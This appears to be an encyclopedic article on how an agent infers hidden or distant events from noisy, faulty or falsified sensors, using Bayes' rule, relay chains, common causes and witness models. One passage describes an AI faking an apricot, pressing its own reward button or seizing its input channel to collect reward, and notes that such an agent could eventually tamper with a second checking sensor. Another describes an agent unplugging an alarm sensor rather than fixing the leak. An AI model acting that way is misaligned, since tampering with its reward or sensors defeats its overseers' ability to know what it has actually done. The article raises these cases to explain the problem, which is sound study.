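# Sensor reliability and the inference of distant events by an intelligent agent

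## What an agent knows when it has only its sensors

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an intelligent agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot, or a program that runs a power grid. The agent gets this information through sensors, but most of what it needs to know about is beyond their direct reach. A smoke detector reacts to particles in its own chamber, while the fire may be two floors down. A doctor has to treat an infection based on a test result. Sensor reliability is how strongly a reading is tied to the event it should indicate. Inferring distant events means reasoning from readings to events that the agent cannot observe because they are far away, in the past, or hidden behind a chain of intermediate causes.

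The rule for this inference, Bayes' rule, is more than 250 years old and fits on one line. The difficulty is in the numbers that go into it and, once the agent has goals, in what the agent does with the answer.

### The agent, the reading and the hidden state

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Agents and Environments*, splits an agent into a body and a controller. The body has sensors, which turn light, sound or a bump into signals, and actuators, which turn commands into movements. The controller makes the decisions but has no direct contact with the world. At any moment it has only the current reading, which the textbook calls a "percept", and whatever it has kept in memory. Its commands are no more reliable than its readings. In the textbook's example, a household program orders twelve rolls of toilet paper. The order may fail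 because the shop has run out or the message got lost, and the program can find out only from a later reading of the stock.

Suppose an agent manages a town's water network. A valve at a remote station sometimes leaks, and at each check a sensor there sends the agent a reading of either "alarm" or "no alarm". Whether the valve leaks is a latent variable, a feature of the world that the agent cannot observe directly and has to infer.

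A causal graph shows the situation as arrows from causes to effects, with a probability rule for each effect. The leak affects the sensor, the sensor produces the reading, the reading changes the agent's belief, and the belief leads to an action, such as sending a repair crew. Another arrow runs from the action back to the valve, since the crew can fix it. There may also be an arrow from the action to the sensor, because a crew that can reach the valve can also unplug the sensor.

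The agent observes only effects of the leak and has to reason back to their cause. For that it needs a sensor model, which gives the probability of each reading for each state the world might be in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) adopts a formalism from operations research that includes such a model, the partially observable Markov decision process. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action, the rewards, and the possible observations. Its observation function, O(s′, a, o), gives the probability of observation o when the agent has taken action a and ended up in state s′. The paper's example is a robot in an office building that sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. If the robot chose each action from its latest reading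 alone, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looked the same. So it keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each place where it might be, given everything it has seen and done so far.

### One alarm

Two numbers describe a sensor that has only two readings. The hit rate is the probability of an alarm if the valve leaks, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm if it does not. Suppose these are 95% and 5%. The agent also needs a prior, which is its probability of a leak before it looks at the reading. Suppose the valve leaks at 1% of checks.

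*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* makes the same distinction with a fire alarm in its section *Bayes' Rule*. The probability that the alarm works if there is a fire measures the alarm's reliability, and the probability of fire measures how fire-prone the building is. This distinction is sound, but the first probability, the hit rate, is a poor measure of reliability on its own, since an alarm that always sounds has a hit rate of 100%.

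Bayes' rule combines the three numbers, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The rule, in the form that Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* proves, runs:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reading if the event happened, divided by its probability if the event did not happen. For the alarm that is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The posterior odds are therefore 19 to 99, and the probability of a leak is 19 / 118, or about 16%.

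The probability of a leak together with an alarm is P(leak) × P(alarm | leak), where the bar means "given". The probability of an alarm with no leak is P(no leak) × P(alarm | no leak). These are the only two possibilities after an alarm, and dividing the first probability by the second gives the rule. Counting gives the same result. In 10,000 checks, the valve leaks 100 times, and 95 of those leaks set off the alarm. The alarm also goes off in 495 of the 9,900 checks without a leak, so 95 of the 590 alarms are real.

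Most people guess far higher than 16%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives a more extreme example, a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, applied to a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson admits surprised him too. The mistake is to treat the test's accuracy as the probability of illness and forget how many healthy people there are to produce false positives.

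The likelihood ratio measures how far a reading should move the agent, and the prior decides where the agent ends up. The same sensor, with the same ratio of 19, leaves agents with different priors in very different places:

| Probability of a leak before the reading | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.19% | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |

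The 95% that people expect appears only in the last row. The column for silence matters too, because no alarm is also a reading. Its likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, so silence makes a leak that was already unlikely very unlikely.

The strength of a single reading as evidence depends only on the ratio of the two rates. As Arbital points out, a positive result from a test with 90% true positives and 30% false positives carries the same weight as one from a test with 60% and 20%. The tests' negative results carry different weights, with ratios of 1 to 7 and 1 to 2, so describing a sensor requires both rates.

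For rare events, reducing false alarms can do more to make a sensor's alarms trustworthy than raising its hit rate. Improving the valve sensor's hit rate from 95% to 100% would raise the probability that an alarm is real from 16.1% to 16.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. Axelsson found the same pattern in software that monitors computer logs for intruders. He assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that a given record had a 2 in 100,000 chance of belonging to an attack. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two in three of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected that the person on duty would have stopped paying attention to them.

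An alarm can be useful even if the probability of a leak is only 16% after it sounds. An agent that stored only its best guess would ignore the alarm, because no leak is still the more likely state. For this reason, Kaelbling and colleagues reject the most probable state as a general basis for action. If the crew can prevent the damage, sending it is worthwhile whenever the damage from a missed leak would cost more than about six times as much as the visit. Before the alarm, the damage would have had to cost a hundred times as much to justify a visit.

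### Noise, faults and falsification

Sensors can be "noisy, unreliable, or broken", according to *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, and even a reliable one may leave the state of the world ambiguous. For example, a perfect photograph of a wet floor does not show whether the water came from a leaking valve or a leaking roof. Sensor errors have different causes, so a fix for one kind of error may not work for another.

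The 5% false-alarm rate describes random noise. The sensor occasionally misfires, and each misfire is independent of the others. Taking more readings corrects for this, because independent errors tend to cancel out.

Repeated readings don't correct for a faulty sensor. A sensor stuck on "no alarm" will keep giving the same wrong reading, and an agent that treats each one as fresh evidence will become very sure that the valve is tight. The agent has to include the sensor's condition in its model as an unknown. In the textbook's section on Bayes' rule, an agent does this for a light switch, using the switch's position, input and output to infer whether it is working, shorted or upside-down. Other sensors nearby also help. USC Viterbi's *What's Going On* (2017) describes an attempt by Craig Knoblock's team to reconstruct a failed weather or water sensor's data from the rest of the network's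 data.

A sensor can mislead even when all its parts work, if it is connected to the wrong thing. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve opened as it should when the pressure rose, then failed to close, and the reactor began to lose coolant. According to the President's Commission on the accident, the indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators did not recognise the plant's actual condition. The light had been added because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, but it depended only on the command, not on the valve's position. Once the command had been sent, the light looked the same whether the valve closed or stuck open. Its likelihood ratio for a stuck valve was therefore 1, and a reading with that ratio should not change anyone's estimate of whether the valve is stuck. The Institution of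 Chemical Engineers' summary of the accident lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls the "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy.

Falsification is worse than either, because the error now depends on what somebody wants the agent to believe. The agent can't use a hit rate measured over ten years without an attack to predict how a sensor will perform when a thief cuts its wire. Axelsson notes that an attacker can gradually train an anomaly detector to treat his behaviour as normal. Attackers can also exploit noise. Axelsson repeats burglars' advice from 1948 to tackle an alarm system during the facility's normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and will be slack about a real one.

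An agent can also falsify its own sensor readings. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a machine meant to put an apricot on a plate and a human who presses a reward button whenever she sees one there. The machine could fool her with an easily made fake apricot, press the button itself, change how a button press registers in its input, or take over the input channel. In each case it would receive the reward signal without putting a real apricot on the plate. Adding a second sensor to check the first is a good remedy for a fault, but it works against an agent that keeps gaining new abilities only until the agent can tamper with the second sensor too.

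### Predicting readings and modelling the world

An agent can interpret one alarm at one valve with just a prior and a sensor model. To run a whole network, it also needs to know how pipes age and what happens when it closes a gate. A world model is the agent's representation of how the world changes, how the agent's actions affect the world and how the world produces sensor readings. In agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, a world model's purpose is to let the agent predict the outcomes of actions it might take, according to the wiki entry *World model*. The model is always an approximation. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes two extremes in its section *Acting with Reasoning*. A robot may rely entirely on its model, ignoring its sensors and working out its position from its own movements, until a slipping wheel has made the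 estimate useless. Or it may keep no model and react to each reading.

Machine learning researchers use the term "world model" for two different things. The first, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls an observation-space model, gives the probability of the next observation from the history of observations and actions, without explicitly representing the underlying state. The second, a latent-state model, represents that hidden state, how it changes and how it shows up in the observations.

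The valve alarm goes off at 5.9% of checks, with leaks accounting for 0.95 percentage points and false alarms for 4.95. A model that forecast a 5.9% chance of an alarm at each check would be perfectly calibrated without representing leaks at all. The same forecast would be correct if the valve never leaked and the sensor misfired at 5.9% of checks.

There are practical reasons to do more than forecast readings. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a robotics tutorial, observes that raw readings are full of variation that does not matter for the task, including sensor noise. When one reading does not reveal the state, predicting the next reading well requires a summary of the past, so a model has to maintain a latent state, according to the survey *World Models* (2026).

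But a latent state is a set of numbers inside the model, and it need not correspond to a leak. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires the latent state to represent the environment rather than just compress a reading. It must summarise more of the world than the current observation, change over time in a way that constrains the future, and reflect the consequences of actions. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The model should recover all the information about the state from the observations. Encoding today's observation and running the model forward one step should also give the same result as letting the world take the step and encoding tomorrow's observation. This definition assumes that the state determines the observation, with no randomness. The valve sensor violates that assumption because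 a leak and a tight valve can both produce an alarm, and the most any model can infer from one alarm is a 16% chance of a leak.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives outside observers a test for whether a trained network represents the world behind its inputs. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if it first computes a simplified state from the image, such as the robot's place on a floor plan, then computes the motor commands from that state, and if the state matches the real room. The paper adds conditions to rule out a match that follows trivially from the data or the task, and leaves the effects of actions to later work. For the water network, the most informative cases would be the checks at which the alarm sounds without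 a leak or stays silent during one. A quantity inside the network that followed the alarm in those cases would be a model of the sensor.

The two kinds of model can lead an agent to act differently. After an alarm, the agent can send a crew to mend the valve or to unplug the sensor. Either way, the next reading is likely to be "no alarm". In a model of readings alone, the two actions may differ only in cost, and unplugging is cheaper. In a model that includes the leak, they also differ in whether the leak gets fixed. An agent with this better model might still unplug the sensor if its goal is to silence the alarm. *Locality of goals* compares a thermostat, whose goal concerns only the number its sensor delivers, with humans, most of whose goals concern the environment.

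There are two problems. The first is how an agent can infer from its readings that a valve is leaking, when the sensor may be noisy, stuck or controlled by someone else. The second is how to build an agent that wants the valve repaired, and would still want that if silencing the alarm took less effort.

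## Reasoning back from a reading to a distant cause

So far the valve's alarm has gone straight from the sensor to the agent. A remote station is more likely to send it by radio, through relays that sometimes garble it. Suppose there is one relay, and it flips the message 10% of the time, turning "alarm" into "no alarm" or the reverse. The agent receives only what the relay sends on.

If the valve leaks, an alarm can reach the agent in two ways. Either the sensor sounds and the relay transmits the message correctly (0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%), or the sensor stays silent and the relay flips the message (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%). The hit rate is therefore 86%. The same calculation for a tight valve gives a false-alarm rate of 14%. The relay reduces the likelihood ratio from 19 to about 6.1. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises the probability of a leak from 1% to 5.8%, compared with 16% for an alarm received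 directly from the sensor.

### How evidence weakens along a chain

A formula makes this quicker for many relays. If the hit rate is h, the false-alarm rate is f and the relay's error rate is e, then the hit rate after the relay is h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e, which simplifies to e + h(1 − 2e). The false-alarm rate becomes e + f(1 − 2e). The relay therefore multiplies the gap between the two rates, h − f, by 1 − 2e.

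With a 10% error rate, each relay multiplies the gap by 0.8. The sensor's own gap is 0.9, so after n relays the gap d is 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ. Because the sensor and the relays err equally often in both directions, the hit rate is (1 + d)/2, the false-alarm rate is (1 − d)/2, and the likelihood ratio of an alarm is (1 + d)/(1 − d).

| Relays | Gap between the rates | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Probability of a leak after an alarm |
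|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 19 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 6.1 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 3.7 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.2% |

With five relays, 10,000 checks would bring the agent about 3,555 alarms, of which about 65 would come from real leaks. The last column sinks towards 1%, the probability the agent started with. A long noisy chain leaves a careful agent with its prior. An agent that forgot about the relays would still multiply its odds by 19 and end up at 16%, about nine times too high. (The agent here knows the error rates, which in practice it may have to estimate.)

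A relay that flips every message does no harm if the agent knows about the flipping. It multiplies the gap by −1, which leaves the size of the gap unchanged, and the agent can read the messages in reverse. The worst relay makes unpredictable errors half the time. Its factor is 0, so its messages carry no evidence about the distant event.

The general law behind the table is the data-processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average, in bits. If X affects Z only through Y, then

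I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I stands for mutual information. The proof counts what Y and Z together carry about X in two ways. It is what Y carries plus whatever Z adds for someone who already knows Y, and that addition is zero, because Z depends on X only through Y. It is also what Z carries plus whatever Y adds for someone who already knows Z, which can't be less than zero. So Y carries at least as much as Z.

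In the valve example, the agent's uncertainty before any reading is only about 0.081 bits because a leak is so unlikely. The sensor's own reading removes 0.037 bits on average. This falls to 0.019 bits after the reading passes through one relay, and to 0.0026 bits after five.

If a leak and a tight valve produce the same message, a computer that receives only that message will process it the same way in both cases and can't determine which occurred, however good its program is. General knowledge about valves can improve the computer's prior, but that knowledge was available without the message. Processing can still make evidence easier to use, as sharpening makes a photograph easier to read, but it can't add detail about the scene that the camera failed to record.

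Repeating the message before information is lost does help. If each relay sent its message three times, the next took a majority vote, and the errors were independent, the error rate per link would fall from 10% to 2.8%. After five links, the likelihood ratio would then be about 5.1 instead of 1.8. The vote has to happen at each link, while the sender still has the message, because copying the final output three times would add no information.

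The inequality implies that a cause close to the reading always carries at least as much information about the reading as a cause further back. This is a problem for anyone who tries to use labels to teach an agent a goal about distant events.

### Rival causes and shared causes

Most situations have more branches than a line of relays. In a general causal graph, the agent writes the probability of each complete story as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. It then discards the stories that conflict with its readings, adds up the probabilities of the rest, and finds the share of that total belonging to stories that contain the event of interest. The calculation for one relay used this method, summing over the sensor's two possible outputs.

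The graph also shows what the agent can ignore. If an engineer brings back the sensor's own log from the station, the radio message gives the agent no further evidence about the leak, because the leak affects the message only through the sensor's reading. The reading "screens off" the leak from the message, meaning that the two are no longer dependent once the reading is known.

When two independent causes share an effect, knowing that the effect occurred makes them dependent. The standard example comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs. Either a burglary or an earthquake can set off a house's alarm. In the usual textbook version, the two are independent, with a probability of 0.001 for a burglary and 0.002 for an earthquake. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 for a burglary alone, 0.29 for an earthquake alone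 and 0.001 if neither happens.

Over a million such periods, the alarm would sound about 2,516 times:

| What happened | Alarms per million |
|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 2 |
| Burglary only | 938 |
| Earthquake only | 579 |
| Neither | 997 |

An owner who hears that the alarm has gone off should therefore put the probability of a burglary at 940 / 2,516, or 37%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, only the first and third rows still apply, and the probability drops to about 0.3%. If the owner had instead learned that there was no earthquake, the probability would have risen to 48%. Burglars have no influence on earthquakes, but the report makes a burglary less likely because it accounts for the alarm, which was the only reason to suspect a burglar. This effect is called explaining away.

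An agent that reads sensors needs this pattern constantly, because almost every reading has a mundane alternative explanation. If the water agent learns that a power surge hit the station just before the alarm, and surges always trip the sensor, the alarm is no longer evidence of a leak.

The reverse arrangement, one cause with two effects, supports an old argument for inferring causes nobody has seen. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set it out in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death. Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* quotes his formulation: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". In Reichenbach's examples, two lamps in a room go out together, which suggests a blown fuse, and several actors get food poisoning, which suggests a shared meal.

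The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states that if two events A and B happen together more often than they would by chance, P(A and B) > P(A)P(B), and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause that makes them conditionally independent, or "screens them off" from each other. The encyclopedia's supplement *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* lists the full conditions: A and B must be independent both when the cause C is present and when it is absent, C must make each more likely, and C must be neither certain nor impossible.

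A second sensor on the valve could have the same error rates as the first, with independent errors. Each sensor would sound at 5.9% of checks, so if their alarms were unrelated, both would sound at about 0.35% of checks. In fact, both would sound at 1.15%, more than three times as often, because leaks set off both. When both sound, the likelihood ratios multiply to 361 and the probability of a leak reaches 78%.

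Knowing that two alarms have a shared cause doesn't tell the agent which cause it is. Suppose a power surge occurs at one check in 200 and trips both sensors whatever the state of the valve. Two alarms then make a leak only 55% likely, and if the agent learns that there was a surge, the probability goes back to 1%. Similarly, in Reichenbach's example, the lamps going out together is evidence of a blown fuse but gives no information about the bulbs. Two agreeing reports are also much weaker evidence than they seem if both passed through the same relay.

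The principle also has exceptions. An older version of the encyclopedia's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* begins with two geysers a mile apart that nearly always erupt together. It accepts that the principle can be used to infer unobserved and even unobservable events, but adds that the principle does not appear to be universally valid and that philosophers disagree about when it holds. Explaining away provides one kind of exception. Someone who looked only at nights when the alarm went off would find that burglaries and the absence of earthquakes went together, because of how the nights were selected rather than because of a common cause.

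Quantum physics provides another exception to the common cause principle. Measurements of spin on separated particles can be correlated, but according to the encyclopedia article *Common Cause Principle*, no single common cause can account for the correlations in all directions of measurement. Such a cause would imply Bell's inequality, a limit that real particles exceed in experiments. For valves and geysers, the principle is best treated as a very good reason to look for a shared origin, though it doesn't prove that there is one.

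### What survives a very long chain

People can infer the temperature of stars and the age of rocks, even though the table of relays suggests that distance destroys all information. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) asks what kind of information lasts. The title refers to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line until it becomes nonsense.

Call the original message M₀ and the later ones M₁, M₂ and so on, each depending only on the one before. By the data-processing inequality, the mutual information with M₀ cannot increase from one message to the next. It also cannot fall below zero, so if it is finite to begin with, it must level off. After many steps it is close to its limit, and later steps pass on the remaining information almost perfectly.

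If Mₙ₊₁ contains exactly the same information about M₀ as Mₙ does, some function of Mₙ must always equal some function of Mₙ₊₁, and this shared quantity contains all of that information. Wentworth calls this equality a deterministic constraint. Suppose each radio message also contains the station's number, which the relays copy without error while they continue to garble the alarm. After a hundred relays, the agent still knows which station sent the message but has practically no evidence about the leak.

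Wentworth applies this to physics by treating successive layers of the world as messages. The air between a toaster and a thermometer passes on information about the toaster's temperature layer by layer. The air gets steadily cooler along the way, which the agent can correct for, but random currents add noise. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the information about where each molecule was, while the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Those are the quantities that help with long-range predictions, which would explain why physicists describe a gas by its temperature, density and pressure.

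The theorem does not prove that only exactly conserved information survives, though it is often summarized that way. Wentworth himself describes an exception. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first, throws the first away, cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and continues. Every cut adds an independent error of standard deviation σ, so no string exactly matches its parent and no step has an exact constraint. Yet the average length in each generation remains informative about the original length, and the standard deviation of its total error never exceeds σ, because the errors cancel out over a growing number of copies. If each string were copied only once, the error would grow without limit. The constraint needs to become exact only in the limit, which redundant copies can achieve.

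*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) states the theorem formally and proves it. The theorem requires a Markov chain, a sequence in which each variable depends on the past only through the one before it, and the variables must be discrete or have a probability density. The function that carries the information can be the posterior, P(M₀ | Mₙ), and the theorem shows that it converges as n grows. The result is much less surprising in this form. A reader commenting on Wentworth's post calls the mathematics close to tautological, since an agent obviously needs to keep only its posterior, and the posterior must eventually stop losing information.

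Chan, Lang and Jenner also describe the theorem's limits. It applies only at infinite distance, whereas most useful facts have a limited range. A gear's speed, for example, matters to somebody a few feet away but is lost in noise in another galaxy. The theorem also doesn't show that the surviving information is small or simple, since it holds equally for a chain that preserves everything. In the appendix that opens with *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, they correct this common misreading, which they find in some of Wentworth's own summaries. Finally, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent could use the information that survives. A good cipher, for example, preserves all the information in a message but makes it unreadable in practice.

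The assumption that information passes along a chain also needs care. Players of Telephone may not ask for a repeat, but an agent often can, and an archive may hold a record that nobody has remembered for a century. The theorem covers such cases only if each layer includes every place where the information is stored, and those places are hard to identify in a real environment. The theorem is a good reason to look for quantities that stay constant or exist in many copies, but it gives no estimate of how far information about a particular fact will travel.

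Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, do without the infinite chain. They consider two or more observed variables and a latent variable that satisfies two conditions. The first, mediation, requires the observed variables to be independent given the latent one, which is Reichenbach's screening off. The second, redundancy, requires each observed variable alone to determine the latent one. Temperature satisfies both conditions for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. The chunks have the same temperature, so either one is enough to determine it, and given that temperature, the state of one chunk provides no information about the state of the other.

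A redundant variable is provably a function of any variable that mediates, because information present in two places must have passed through whatever connects them. If two agents make the same predictions about the observed variables, and one explains them by a latent variable that is both redundant and mediating, that variable can be worked out from whatever mediating variable the other agent uses. Both models therefore contain it, even if they look nothing alike. The result holds approximately when the conditions do, which makes it more useful at finite distances than the telephone theorem.

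The leak fails the test with two single readings. It mediates between them, but one alarm puts the probability of a leak at only 16%, which is far from settling the question. With two batches of a hundred independent readings each, the leak would pass almost perfectly, because either batch would make it nearly certain whether the valve leaks. Many distant events never leave that many traces, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that a suitable latent variable does not always exist.

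### Events that no sensor will ever report

Some events leave no trace that will ever reach the agent. For example, a space probe's transmitter might fail while the probe is moving away from the Sun at 15 kilometres per second. Ignoring gravity, the probe will travel about 473 million kilometres in the next year. If the last readings fixed its speed to within one metre per second, they fix its new position to within about 32,000 kilometres. With no reading from that position, the agent reasons back from the old readings to the probe's state at last contact, then forward from that state by the laws of motion. In the causal graph, the old readings and the present position are both effects of the probe's state at last contact.

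Another spacecraft might one day find the probe, but *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a case in which observation eventually becomes impossible. Yudkowsky imagines a photon sent into the empty space between clusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing that happens to the photon after a certain time can ever affect anyone on Earth. He argues that we should not believe the photon then stops existing, because that would break the conservation of energy and nearly every other known law of physics.

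Yudkowsky's argument depends on how simplicity is measured. He uses two mathematical versions of Occam's razor, Solomonoff induction and minimum message length, which measure a theory by the length of the program or message needed to state it. A theory that takes 100 bits has about 2¹⁰⁰ rivals of the same length, so it starts with a prior of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A billion more galaxies that obey the same equations add nothing to the length, as long as the theory's success doesn't depend on specifying where each particle began. A law that photons vanish when they pass out of reach would add to it. These versions of the razor therefore don't favour a universe that ends where observation does, although the usual rule against multiplying entities beyond necessity might seem to.

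If that clause took 20 bits to write, the theory containing it would start out about a million times less probable than the plain laws. Both theories predict the same readings forever, so every reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the factor of a million never changes.

Yudkowsky says he first thought the belief rested on such a prior, but later decided that this was not quite right. In his final account, people assign probability to general laws, which a great many experiments support, and the photon's survival follows from those laws. He calls this belief in the implied invisible. He rejects belief in an additional invisible, such as believing without evidence that this particular photon hit a speck of dust. The distinction is useful because it keeps the argument from justifying belief in ghosts. But the argument still depends on simplicity, since the experiments equally support the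 plain laws and the same laws with a clause that makes the photon vanish. Anyone who denies that simplicity is a guide to truth can resist the conclusion, but they will then have trouble with ordinary predictions too, because countless rules fit every reading so far and give different predictions for tomorrow's.

Verificationists make the more basic objection that it is meaningless to affirm or deny the photon's survival. On their view, associated with the logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s, a factual statement has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. The photon's survival makes no difference to any observation on Earth, so they would have the agent drop the question.

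In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky argues that a statement can have meaning even if nobody can test it. His example is the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. This seems plainly false, and a statement has to mean something to be false. He proposes instead that a statement must be about things one can reach by tracing causal links from oneself, in either direction. Someone who saw a spaceship being built can refer to it after it has crossed the cosmological horizon, because the shipyard caused both what they saw and the ship. Yudkowsky also makes the larger claim that the universe is a fabric of causes and effects. Commenters objected to this because causal graphs look like tools for observers with limited knowledge. The agent does not need the larger claim, only a model in which the causal links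 from the shipyard continue past the horizon.

A verificationist can also adopt a weaker rule, which requires only that somebody could make the observation. The statement about the ship is then meaningful because the crew can check it. But the verificationist has to give up the idea that a statement's meaning for an agent depends on that agent's own future readings.

Yudkowsky's last reason is practical. Suppose a ship could found a colony so far away that no message from it could ever return. Whether the launch is worth its cost depends on whether people will live there, so whoever decides whether to launch needs a probability for an event that no later reading will confirm. The example shows why the question needs an answer, but caring about the colonists is not evidence that they will exist.

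## Working out how reliable a sensor is

So far the water agent has known its valve sensor's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Somebody has to measure them first, and the obvious way is calibration. An engineer opens the valve at every check for a few months, notes whether it leaked, and counts how often the alarm sounded with and without a leak.

Calibration requires an error-free way of finding the truth, which doctors call a gold standard, but often there isn't one. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. They also warn against treating a fallible check as perfect. If the engineer sometimes misjudges the valve, the engineer's mistakes are counted as the sensor's, and the sensor looks less reliable than it is.

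Calibration is slow when the event is rare. If the valve is leaking at 1% of inspections, a thousand inspections will find about ten leaks. The 990 or so inspections without a leak are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within a point or two, but ten leaks are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. Even if the sensor catches all ten, its true hit rate could be as low as 74%, since a sensor with that rate would still catch all ten about one time in twenty. If an event has never happened, such as the collapse of a particular dam, there are no past cases from which to estimate the hit rate. Engineers can stage a leak, but the sensor may not respond to it as it would to a real one.

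The measured error rates may also not hold outside the conditions of the test. Walter and Irwig give the example of breast screening, where a mammogram's error rates may differ between younger and older women because breast tissue changes in mass and density with age. Similarly, a sensor calibrated in summer may behave differently in frost.

### When the sensor itself may be broken

Suppose the agent also watches a reservoir for contamination, which is present on one day in a thousand. The sensor has a 99% chance of working, and a working sensor is always right. A broken one reports contamination half the time, whether or not the water is contaminated. One morning the sensor reports contamination.

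The agent now has two unknowns, the water and the sensor, and has to consider them together. Over a million such days, the sensor would report contamination about 5,990 times:

| Water | Sensor | Reports of contamination per million days |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | Sound | 990 |
| Contaminated | Broken | 5 |
| Clean | Sound | 0 |
| Clean | Broken | 4,995 |

The water is contaminated in 995 of these cases, and the sensor is broken in 5,000 of them. One report has therefore raised the probability of contamination from 0.1% to about 17% and the probability of a fault from 1% to about 83%. The agent should order a water test and send a technician.

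In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume weighs a reported miracle against the miracle of the testimony being false, and says he will "always reject the greater miracle". At the reservoir, false reports occur on about 0.5% of days and contamination on only 0.1%, so a false report is the smaller miracle and Hume would not believe the sensor.

Hume also held that testimony loses force as the reported fact becomes more unusual. Langtry's *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous* takes this principle as the conclusion of the first stage of Hume's argument. Under Bayes' rule, the testimony loses force only because the prior is lower, since the report's likelihood ratio is 0.995 / 0.005 = 199 however rare contamination is. The agent also trusts the sensor less after the report when contamination is rarer.

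The reservoir sensor follows a model of witnesses from Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A witness is either perfectly reliable or a "randomiser", who reports the event with probability *a* whether or not it happened. Real witnesses don't report at random, but *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) points out that the model suits an agent that knows almost nothing about how an unreliable source produces its reports.

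A sound source reports the event as often as it happens, with probability P(event), while a broken one reports it with probability a. A positive report therefore multiplies the odds that the source is sound by P(event)/a. This raises the agent's trust in the source if the agent already thought the event more likely than a, and lowers it if the agent thought the event less likely. At the reservoir, the ratio is 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, which turns odds of 99 to 1 into about 1 to 5.

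The model assumes that the event doesn't affect whether the source is sound. Merdes and colleagues find this reasonable for most testimony, since vaccines can't change the character of a person who makes claims about them. The assumption is less safe for sensors, because a flood can short-circuit the sensor that should report it. In that case, the graph needs an arrow from the event to the sensor's condition.

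### When witnesses agree

An agent could try to avoid the second unknown by giving the reservoir sensor average rates of 99.5% hits and 0.5% false alarms. This works for one report, and the answer is still 17%. But if the same sensor reports contamination again an hour later and the agent multiplies the odds by 199 a second time, it ends up 97.5% sure of contamination. That is far too high, because both reports came from a sensor that was probably broken. The correct figure is 28% if a broken sensor tosses its coin afresh for each report, and 17% if it keeps repeating its first answer.

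Reports from two sensors with independent chances of being broken do justify a 97.5% probability of contamination. They also restore most of the trust in each sensor. The first sensor was only 17% likely to be sound after its own report, but this rises to 97% once the second sensor agrees, slightly below the initial 99%. Trust in a sensor ends up higher than it began only if the other sensors' reports by themselves make the event more probable than a, which is 50% here. One other report gives contamination a probability of only 17%, but two others give it 97.5%, so three agreeing sensors raise the trust in each to 99.5%.

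Agreement is stronger evidence when guessers would rarely agree by chance. Suppose one of a hundred suspects committed a robbery, and each of two witnesses has a 50% chance of being reliable. An unreliable witness picks a suspect at random, so a is 1%. When one witness names a suspect, the probability that the suspect is guilty rises from 1% to about 50%, and trust in the witness stays at 50%. If the other witness independently names the same suspect, the probability of guilt rises to 99% and trust in each witness rises to 98%.

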